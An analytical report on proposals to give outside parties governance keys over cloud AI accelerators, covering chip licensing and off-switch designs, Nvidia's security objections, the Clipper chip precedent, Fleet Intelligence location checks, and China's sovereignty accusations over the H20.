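# Security and sovereignty objections to outside control of governance keys on cloud AI chips

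## What a governance key does and who can hold it

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A cloud company can have tens of thousands of them in its data centers and rents them to customers. All the accelerators one company runs are its fleet, and that company is their operator, whether or not it designed them. The chips interest people who want enforceable rules for AI because few firms can make them and nobody can copy them like software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with data and algorithms, which anyone can duplicate and send around the world.

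Some proposals would build rules about a chip's location or use into the chip itself and give someone other than its operator a governance key, a private cryptographic key whose signatures the chip needs or must obey under those rules. The outside key holder could be the chip's vendor, a regulator, a foreign state or an international body. Critics object on security grounds that such a key adds a way to attack critical infrastructure and creates a single point of failure for all of it. They also object on sovereignty grounds that it puts a country's computing under a foreign power. The strength of either objection depends on what the key can do, which differs a good deal between proposals.

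### The keys a fleet already depends on

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The holder signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. With a well-chosen algorithm, working out the private key from the public one takes more computation than anyone has. A chip can therefore store the public key openly without enabling the chip's owner to forge a permission. Whoever has the private key has control, and organisations usually keep that key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key.

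An Nvidia H100 already depends on keys of this kind to start. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of that chip, describes a startup sequence that begins at the root of trust, the small part of a system that checks the first code to run and on which all later checks depend. On the H100, this is a read-only program inside the GPU and, on some boards, a separate controller as well. It checks the signature on the first security processor's firmware (the low-level code that operates the chip). That processor then checks Nvidia's signature on the next processor's firmware. An operator therefore cannot load firmware it wrote itself. Rollback protection also prevents it from loading any version below the minimum version number recorded on the chip.

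Another set of keys is used for attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At boot, the chip derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and it uses that key to sign a report of 64 records. To check the report, a customer follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. The customer's software also uses Nvidia's online services to check for revoked certificates and get the expected measurements. A fleet of H100s therefore already depends on an outside party for attestation. The licensing proposals would add a signature that the chip must keep renewing in order to work.

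### Four powers

Whoever holds a governance key, or checks a chip's key, may be able to learn where the chip is, allow or block its use, change its firmware, or read its data.

Location verification usually works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area. The private key stays inside the chip, and the outside party needs only the matching public key and some servers. An outside party can therefore locate a chip without holding a key that could stop it. However, vendor attestation does not cover where a machine physically is, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026).

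The holder of a governance key permits or denies use of a chip through a licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which the chip stops working or slows down. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of Intel chips.

Changing firmware is the broadest of these powers because it can override the others. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme that a vendor could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The regulator signs the licences, and the chip checks them against the regulator's public key. But that key is stored in the firmware, which is protected only by the manufacturer's signature. A manufacturer could sign a new version with a different regulator's key in it, or with no licence check at all. The signature makes the chip accept the update, but in a data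 center the operator still has to install it.

Nvidia's confidential computing mode shields a customer's work even from the operator of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists prompts, generated text and model weights among the things the mode protects, in GPU memory and on the links between chips. A licence key would not give its holder access to this data, but the firmware key might, because the protection depends on the vendor's keys. Someone who controlled those keys could in principle approve firmware that copies data out and then vouch for that firmware as genuine. Outsiders would struggle to rule this out because much of the relevant code is closed.

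These differences matter because public argument tends to treat "location verification", "kill switch" and "backdoor" as the same thing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is an example of location verification. It can show where a GPU is operating but cannot disable the GPU or alter its behaviour, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. A kill switch lets someone other than the operator disable a chip remotely, and it can be entirely public. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) sets out the design of one, down to the number of transistors. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal access controls. The usual example is the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency developed with a built-in route for government agencies to reach voice messages, although the government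 argued for that route in public. An unauthorised function that a chip maker's employee slipped into signed firmware would fit the definition better.

### Petrie's licence cycle

Petrie's off-switch is the most detailed licensing design so far, and it shows what it means in practice for a chip to need a signature. He proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential function of the chip, such as addition or data routing.

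1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, and the logic it controls does not run.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, here 128 bits long.
3. The chip exports the nonces, and its owner sends them to the authorizer, the party with the private key, as a request for permission.
4. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and returns it.
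5. The block verifies the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit, and confirms that the licence matches its current nonce.
6. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation.
7. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its logic until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that, for a million chips over five years, the chance of a new nonce repeating one already licensed is about 10⁻²⁵. (His stated inputs give about 10⁻²⁶, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.) Wiring the public key into the circuit also closes the gap in his earlier scheme, because no firmware update could replace the key.

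Petrie calls the block a "deadman's switch". Under the licence scheme, a chip that is cut off from the network uses up its allowance and stops. He rejects the alternative of letting a chip run until it receives an "off" signal, because there is no reliable way to get that signal to a chip in an unknown location, behind shielding and without an internet connection. A smuggler could block the signal just by unplugging the network cable. The licence scheme can also stop honest operators' chips, because nothing on the chip distinguishes a refusal from a broken connection. The chip therefore fails closed, meaning that it stops whenever permission does not arrive.

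The large number of blocks defends against physical tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how an attacker can disturb a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a firmware signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. With thousands of separate blocks, the attacker would have to defeat most of them, rather than a single check, without damaging the logic beside them. The blocks would take little room. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

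The 2024 firmware scheme is cruder but needs no new chip hardware. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number higher than any that chip has used before, and grants a fixed number of clock cycles. The paper's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

### Who could hold the keys

Petrie leaves the choice of authorizer open, mentioning domestic regulators and countries that belong to an international agreement. This choice cannot be left for engineers to settle later. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, states that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governance authority, which makes custody "a first-class trust assumption". Custody here covers who holds the key, where they keep it and whose consent they need to use it.

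| Holder | Learn location | Permit or deny use | Change firmware | Read data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knows it already, and could misreport it | Can unplug any chip; with the licence key it could also license itself without limit | Decides when to install updates; with the signing key it could remove any restriction | Can read customers' data unless confidential computing is on |
| Vendor | Could spot smuggled chips, and watch its customers expand | Could enforce its terms of sale, or cut off a customer | Has the signing key for its own chips today | Could sign firmware that copies data out |
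| Regulator | Could audit exports | Could stop stolen chips or an unlawful training run | Could tighten or lift a rule on chips already in use | Could inspect AI development, or spy on the firms it oversees |
| Foreign state | Could map another country's computing | Could halt that computing in a dispute | Could add functions that the host country never agreed to | Could take models and state secrets |
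| Quorum (k of n holders must sign) | Could release a location only by agreement | Could issue licences only by agreement | Could approve new rules only by agreement | Could open protected records only by agreement |

A governance key does not restrain an operator that holds it, so the proposals give the key to someone else. Binding commitments, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), are a partial exception. An owner voluntarily puts its chips under a rule that it cannot remove for a fixed period, and others can verify that the rule is in force.

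The vendor is the easiest outside holder to arrange, since it already signs the firmware. But Petrie argues in the 2024 paper that chip makers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because refusing one would bring them bad publicity, which gives them a conflict of interest. He would have a regulator sign the licences and let chip makers distribute them from their existing servers. When a company such as Google designs the chips it runs, the vendor is also the operator, so a key held by the vendor is not held by an outsider.

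A quorum spreads the decision among several parties. If two of three regulators must sign each licence, no regulator can issue or block one alone. Petrie and Aarne apply the same idea to changes in the rules, proposing chips that would accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, had authorised it. Different updates could require different signatories. An update could also change who must approve the next one, so the initial list of signatories does not permanently determine who has control.

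### What exists and what is only a design

Operators can already buy accelerators with signed firmware, rollback protection, attestation and confidential computing. Location checking is also on the market. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence to developers on 11 May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source, read-only program on the customer's servers that sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it adds cryptographic attestation. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said before the release that the location estimate comes from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

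Until recently most customers could decline to take part. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia required enrolment only from Southeast Asian cloud providers that wanted official partner status, and did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November Nvidia announced that all neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That figure measures how widely the software is installed and is little evidence of whether it would catch a determined smuggler, and Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require a location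 or inventory check on exported chips, had not become law by 4 December, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

Licensing for AI accelerators is still only a proposal. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms by readiness. It listed embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licences among those that still need research and development, and called shared cryptographic control of training runs speculative, with no prototype. Its "near-term" rating for software location checks is already out of date, since Fleet Intelligence became generally available a month later. The off-switches will probably take longer. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year and work on chips already sold. Anything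 that needs new circuits has to wait for new chips to be made and old ones to fall out of use, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work.

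## Nvidia's security case against kill switches

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, opposed remote shutdown functions before any law required one. The best-known statement of the security objection is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published on 5 August 2025. Nvidia was under pressure from two governments at the time. Days earlier, China's cyber regulator had met with the company about alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its chips (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The White House had confirmed that it was considering chip tracking to curb smuggling (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

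### Reber's denial and his argument

"NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," Reber writes. This combines a factual claim, that the chips Nvidia has sold have no such features, with a policy claim, that governments should not require them. Neither claim supports the other. Finding a hidden switch in an existing chip would embarrass Nvidia but wouldn't weaken its reasons for thinking such switches dangerous. And the absence of a switch today doesn't show that adding one would be a mistake.

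Reber offers only the company's word for the denial. Nvidia repeated it more exactly in a December 2025 statement to Reuters, which appears in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, saying that no feature of its GPUs allows Nvidia or a remote actor to disable them. This can be true of what the chips contain now, but Nvidia could still make it false by using its firmware-signing key to offer operators an update with a licence check in it.

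The policy argument has five premises:

1. **Single point of failure.** Good security relies on "defense in depth", several layers of protection arranged so that no one weakness can compromise or stop a system. A kill switch is one such weakness.
2. **Permanence.** A switch wired into a chip is "a permanent flaw beyond user control".
3. **Attack.** Hackers and hostile states will find the switch and use it.
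4. **Consent.** The switch works without the user's knowledge and consent. Reber compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.
5. **Trust.** Customers will lose confidence in US technology, which will damage the country's economy and its security.

He concludes that governments should never require such controls and should keep to the established policy of making companies fix vulnerabilities. He points to the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that governments and industry worked together to eliminate, as the model.

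Some of Nvidia's argument applies only to secret controls. Reber writes that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", but the licensing proposals are public, so the argument against them has to hold for controls that everyone knows about.

Attackers could exploit a disclosed control by stealing the private key, finding a mistake in the circuit or interrupting the supply of licences. What a thief could do with the key depends on the design. If chips ran until they received a signed "off" command, the thief could stop every chip that the command reached. Petrie's chips accept only permissions, so a thief could hand out licences to smugglers but could not use the key to stop anybody's chips. To stop them, an attacker would have to disrupt the authorizer or its network connections, which takes no key. Reber's phrase "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" therefore fits an off-command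 much better than it fits a licence. His examples, which include CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles, are also broader than the proposals. Petrie's designs are for AI accelerators, so a licence failure would affect a hospital mostly through the cloud services it uses.

Disclosure does not address the objection about single points of failure. If one private key signs the licences for a million accelerators, all of them depend on that key whether or not their owners know it. Location verification is less exposed to this risk because each chip signs with its own key and keeps running if the timing servers go down.

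Permanence is a problem for disclosed controls too, at least when they are built into the circuit. Spectre and Meltdown support Reber's argument on this point more than he acknowledges. They were hardware flaws, but companies could limit the danger in chips already sold by changing the software and low-level code around them. If a thief obtained the private key that matches the public key wired into Petrie's security blocks, nobody could replace the public key. Petrie's earlier firmware scheme avoids this problem only because the vendor can change the firmware.

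Reber goes too far when he declares in a heading that hard-coded, single-point controls are always a bad idea. Nvidia's own H100 has a hard-coded root of trust, and the chip's entire startup process depends on it. Nvidia accepts that risk because signed firmware keeps malicious code out. A governance key would add another dependency of the same kind, but most of its benefit would go to people other than the operator, who bears the risk.

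The premise about consent is harder to judge. A buyer who reads the specifications knows about a disclosed control and arguably consents to it by buying the chip. Some American car lenders fit devices that stop a car from starting when the borrower misses payments, and borrowers sign an agreement allowing this. People can still object to the terms and to how little choice borrowers with poor credit have. An operator would have the same complaint if every fast accelerator on the market came with a licence requirement.

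Openness about chip controls does least to protect trust, and others in the industry have used the trust argument even against disclosed tracking. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, from March 2026, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are. He objects to a government mandate because it would give the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology, and he expects Chinese companies would then advertise their products as free of tracking. He is especially worried that a version of the bill mentioned "workload verification methods", which could mean telling the US government what tasks customers run.

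Flynn draws his evidence from software, where some countries are replacing US programs with open-source ones and others have banned certain US programs from government use. He calls allies' worries about US technology unfounded, but that hardly affects his argument, since a vendor loses the sale whether or not the customer's fear is justified. Neither he nor Reber estimates how many customers would leave, which weakens the argument.

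### The Clipper precedent

Reber cites one historical precedent, the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993 for use in encrypted telephones. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to give callers strong encryption while letting police listen in with legal authority.

Each chip had a serial number and its own 80-bit unit key. The government kept a copy of that key in escrow, to be released under set conditions. It split the unit key U into two parts, A and B, such that U = A ⊕ B, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Neither part alone reveals anything about U. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held one part and a division of the Treasury Department held the other.

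For every call, the two phones agreed on a temporary session key. The chip then sent a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field along with the encrypted speech. The field contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted under the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum, a short value for detecting errors or tampering (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole field under a family key common to all Clipper chips, and the receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had checked the field. A wiretap then took three steps:

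1. Investigators recorded the call, opened the field with the family key and read the serial number.
2. They presented their legal authorisation and the serial number to both escrow agencies, and each agency released its part of the unit key.
3. They combined the two parts, decrypted the session key and used it to decrypt the call.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype encryption card that used the same scheme. His paper *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) described a serious flaw. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check a field only by its 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A sender could try random 128-bit strings on his own card until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes. The recipient's chip would accept the fake field, but investigators who opened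 it would find a meaningless serial number and no usable session key. The delay made the trick impractical for a live phone call, but not for e-mail. Two users who cooperated could skip the search.

Reber writes that researchers found flaws which "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software", but this describes Blaze's result poorly. Blaze found a way for Clipper's own users to keep the encryption and shut out the police, not a way for outsiders to listen to other people's calls. The equivalent for accelerators would be a smuggler who gets around a licence check. The result is stronger evidence that a new control might not work than that hackers would take it over. It still gives Reber some support on the wider point, because the NSA's designers made a fairly simple mistake in a system meant for national use, and a mistake in a licence circuit could just as easily be one that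 stops chips.

Blaze's discovery was only one reason Clipper failed. Civil liberties groups had opposed it from the start. The NSA kept the encryption algorithm classified, so outside cryptographers could not examine it freely, and foreign buyers had little reason to want phones that the US government could tap. Using the chip was voluntary, and anyone who wanted privacy without escrow could get free encryption software. The Justice Department was the only significant buyer of Clipper phones, and by 1996 the chip no longer mattered.

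This history supports Reber's argument about trust better than his own account of the history does. The government announced the escrow openly and divided each key between two agencies, and customers still stayed away. But those customers could easily download an alternative, which a cloud company can't do with accelerators. A company that disliked a licence rule would need another supplier of comparable chips. If the rule bound every American vendor, that supplier would probably be Chinese, which is the outcome Flynn fears.

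Supporters of chip controls can reply that Clipper exposed the contents of conversations, whereas a location check or a licence does not, and they are right about confidentiality. A thief with the family key and both escrow databases could have decrypted any Clipper calls he had recorded, including old ones. A stolen licence key would not reveal what a chip had computed, and a location check leaves no private key outside the chip to steal. But a licence is a greater danger to availability than Clipper was, because it lets the authorizer stop every chip the scheme covers, while Clipper gave outsiders no way to disable a phone. The reply also doesn't address the firmware-signing key, which might give access to customers' data, or the workload reports that worry Flynn.

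### Whether the industry could comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and other US chip companies, has also argued that the required controls might not work. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), released in early March, president John Neuffer opposed blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", called the features complex and costly, and warned that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips. The two-paragraph statement gives no technical reason for doubting the mechanisms' feasibility.

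Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him something different in private. When he raised the bill's location requirement in technical discussions, they responded that of course they could do it, according to Infobae's account of an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review*. He added that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment.

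The story's only source is therefore Foster, a politician who wants the bill to pass. He does have relevant expertise, since he worked as a particle physicist and has designed computer chips. In May 2025 he told Reuters that much of the necessary tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

Neuffer and Foster may also be talking about different things. A chip can report its location if its operator cooperates, and Nvidia now offers software for this. It is much less clear whether the report would be reliable if the operator were determined to falsify it. According to Infobae, Nvidia told Reuters that its software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this would help against smuggling. The charge of infeasibility is even weaker if the bill does not require a mechanism in the chip.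 Infobae describes a text that would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that having the chip send a signal was the cheapest option.

The bill would let officials learn where a chip is but not disable it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before going online. He has not claimed that anyone at Nvidia called that feasible, so his account does not help the case for licences.

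### From optional software to a requirement

In December 2025, four months after Reber's post, Nvidia announced software that could do some of what the bill's sponsors wanted. It called the software an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring power, temperature and faults, and did not mention smuggling. Nvidia again denied having kill switches and backdoors, and this time also denied having "hardware tracking technology". The tracking denial covered only hardware, and the new software could estimate a chip's location. That month, TRT World reported security specialists' view that engineers could build location verification without compromising the chip or customers' confidentiality, so the technical objections to a kill switch do not necessarily apply to location verification.

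The product became Fleet Intelligence. Its agent, a program on each server, reads data such as temperature, utilisation, errors and driver versions. On newer chips it also sends signed firmware measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand. They show which chip sent the measurements and whether its firmware is genuine, but not where the chip is.

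Each GPU keeps its own private key. Nvidia controls almost everything else, including the root certificate, the expected values, the servers that check whether a chip passes and the cloud service that stores the results. According to the attestation service's documentation, Nvidia collects each GPU's unique identity and IP addresses, which often reveal a rough location. Nvidia promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them to provide the service or for security and troubleshooting, and it does not list export audits as a purpose.

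Nvidia's contract terms for confidential computing let it collect each device's "unique identity key pair". Taken literally, that would include the private key, which Nvidia could use to forge the chip's signature. The wording is probably just careless, since the documentation mentions only the device's identity and certificates, but a customer with secrets to protect would want it corrected.

Fleet Intelligence concentrates information about many companies' chips in one place. Reber's warning about single points of failure applies to that store, although a thief would get an inventory of the chips but no way to shut them down. Operators can sometimes limit what they share, because the agent can also write to local files or send its data to a different server, according to its public code repository. Nvidia has not said whether neoclouds that must run the tool may use it this way.

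Nvidia's first requirement, in November 2026, was only regional, but it still put pressure on cloud providers because their partner status was at stake, and that status brings preferred access to Nvidia's most sought-after chips, as Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia announced the wider requirement on 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about smuggled chips. According to the press release, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the tool enables customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department. A US agency would thus be checking chips in other countries, and Nvidia would be supplying the tool.

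Press accounts differ on how many companies the requirement covers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says it applies to "some" overseas AI cloud providers, while Business Standard reports that it applies to non-US neoclouds without any exception. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar notes that it has not disclosed any penalties. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites in person after delivery.

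### Whether a required tool has the user's consent

In August 2025, Reber had set the standard that acceptable software should be under the user's control. He rejected the comparison between kill switches and phone-finding features because phone-finding features were "optional software features, controlled by the user", and he praised Nvidia's own tools for working with the user's knowledge and consent.

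Customers are well informed about the required version of Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it publicly, and customers can read the agent's source code, although they cannot tell from it what happens to the data once they reach Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* that "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" is still accurate, since customers install the software themselves and know what it is.

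Consent is more doubtful. A neocloud that has not yet bought chips can treat the tool as a condition of sale and look for another supplier, but one that has built its data centers around Nvidia's products has much less room to refuse. Nvidia has not made clear whether the requirement covers chips that a neocloud already owns. The neocloud's customers, who rent the GPUs, have no say. Nvidia states that the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which would limit what it reveals about their work, but utilization figures can still show when a customer is busy. On any ordinary reading, the tool is no longer optional or fully under the user's control.

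Requiring Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Nvidia's case against kill switches, because it only reads data and a chip that fails a check keeps running. But Nvidia can no longer argue that a function has to be optional to be responsible. Its trade groups will also find it harder to argue that mandatory location checks would drive customers away, now that their largest member in this market has imposed one. If foreign neoclouds move to other suppliers because of the requirement, Flynn will have the evidence about chips that he lacked in March.

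## The sovereignty case: China's accusations and other states' fears of dependence

Reber's argument is mostly about criminals and spies who gain control of a switch. Foreign governments also worry about the switch's rightful owner. If a country's data centers need signatures from the US government, that government can withhold them, however well it guards the key. In July 2025, China officially accused Nvidia of creating risks of this kind with one of its chips, though nobody has publicly shown that the chip contains a switch.

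### The summons over the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, an accelerator it had designed to stay within US export limits. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of H20s sold in China and to submit supporting documents, according to a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

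The CAC cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking and location functions on exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down chips were "mature". It did not name the experts or cite any test of an H20. Its statement said that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had been "exposed", but the state news agency's English version, in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), says only that the chips "have been alleged" to pose such risks. Neither version directly states that the H20 contains a shutdown function. The CAC inferred risks in chips already sold from the claim that the technology was mature, which means only that a company could install it.

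The regulator invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) identifies an article in each that lets officials call in a company when they find significant risks. The article in the Cybersecurity Law covers network operators, and the one in the Data Security Law covers data processing. The one in the Personal Information Protection Law covers companies that process personal information, and it is not clear that a seller of data-center chips does so. A summons is not a penalty, and the fine for failing to fix a known security defect is at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000.

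A formal cybersecurity review posed a greater risk to Nvidia. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American memory chip maker, in March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and other Chinese firms became wary of them. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing later put Nvidia's processors through a security review too, but the CAC does not appear to have published any findings.

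Nvidia denied the charge at once. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Reber's post followed five days later.

The unnamed experts may have been the ones who told Reuters in May that they agreed with Congressman Foster's claim about tracking, though the CAC never confirmed this. If it meant them, it overstated their view, because they agreed that a chip could be tracked but did not report that someone can switch it off.

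Chinese state media went further than the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, said Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor, according to The Sun (Malaysia). The *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs". Neither the CAC nor these outlets appear to have published technical evidence since then, such as a circuit analysis, suspicious code or a demonstration on a working chip.

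The lack of evidence weakens the accusation but does not prove Nvidia's denial, because outsiders cannot read much of the firmware and Nvidia can sign a new version at any time. Nvidia therefore has almost no way to meet the newspaper's demand, and a government that distrusts Washington has some reason to worry about Nvidia's chips whether or not the CAC's experts exist.

### The diplomatic cost of a proposal

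The American calls that the CAC cited were for future mechanisms. Foster and a Republican colleague had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the bill had not moved since, as Tang noted the day after the summons. In its AI Action Plan, published about a week before the summons, the White House told officials to explore "new and existing location verification features", and the reference to existing features is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

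The bill's text also gave the Chinese some grounds for suspicion about shutdown. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a draft with two phases. Location verification would come within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense departments would then study further mechanisms, possibly including "functionality throttling" (slowing a chip down), which the government could require within two years. The draft also prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process, though a Chinese official could fairly question whose due process would apply.

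Washington's proposals did diplomatic damage before any mechanism existed. CSIS treats the H20 affair as an early example of the backlash that embedded controls can provoke. The extent of the damage is hard to judge because Beijing also objects strongly to American measures that involve no chip controls. In the spring of 2026 it reportedly summoned US diplomats over the Match Act, a bill about chipmaking equipment that had not passed, and issued a decree that would let it blacklist people who promote "improper" foreign measures (TimesLIVE, *China criticises US chip equipment bill in run-up to Beijing talks*, 2026). In July it denounced a plan to add the Match Act, the Chip Security Act and a third bill to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Its objections to location checks are hard to separate from the larger dispute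 over whether China may buy or make advanced chips.

### What China bought afterwards

Within weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities sent notices discouraging various companies from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the advice against using the chips was strongest for government and national security work by state enterprises or private firms. By December, Beijing had barred state-funded data centers and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025).

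President Trump then offered a better chip. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. The US Commerce Department set the terms in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists them:

- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that went to customers in the United States.
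- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security.
- Chips entering the country on their way to China incurred a 25% tariff.

Beijing responded slowly and inconsistently. Patria.cz's *Největší trh světa pootevírá dveře*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that in January it was planning to admit some H200s for commercial use but bar them from the military, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure and state enterprises. In late February a US official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any. A report in March that China had given full approval proved premature. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May the United States had cleared ten Chinese buyers, but they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing and Nvidia had delivered nothing.

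The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 chips. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reports that these chips were confined to Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a November Reuters report carried by CNA, says that some H200s had entered the mainland but about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission. On 17 November Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them, without explaining why it stopped.

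Chinese companies have meanwhile built more on domestic accelerators. The AI developer Zhipu opened a one-gigawatt data center without Nvidia chips, according to BGR, which takes this and similar projects as signs that China may not need Nvidia in the long run. China still seems to need Nvidia for now, because by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Training new models is the hardest work to move to domestic chips. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed and had to delay it.

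### Security, bargaining or industrial policy

Beijing may have believed its accusation, used it as leverage in trade talks, or found it a convenient way to help Chinese chip makers. These motives can coexist, and different agencies may have had different ones. But each would lead Beijing to act differently, and more than a year of its actions can now be compared with them.

Genuine fear would explain why the restrictions fell hardest on government and military users. Geopolitechs notes that ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had also warned about foreign chips with hidden remote controls. The American terms for the H200 required every chip to pass through US territory on its way to China, and Engadget reports that this raised new fears of hidden vulnerabilities among Chinese officials. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe a precedent, in which the US National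 Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, implanted surveillance tools and sent the packages on.

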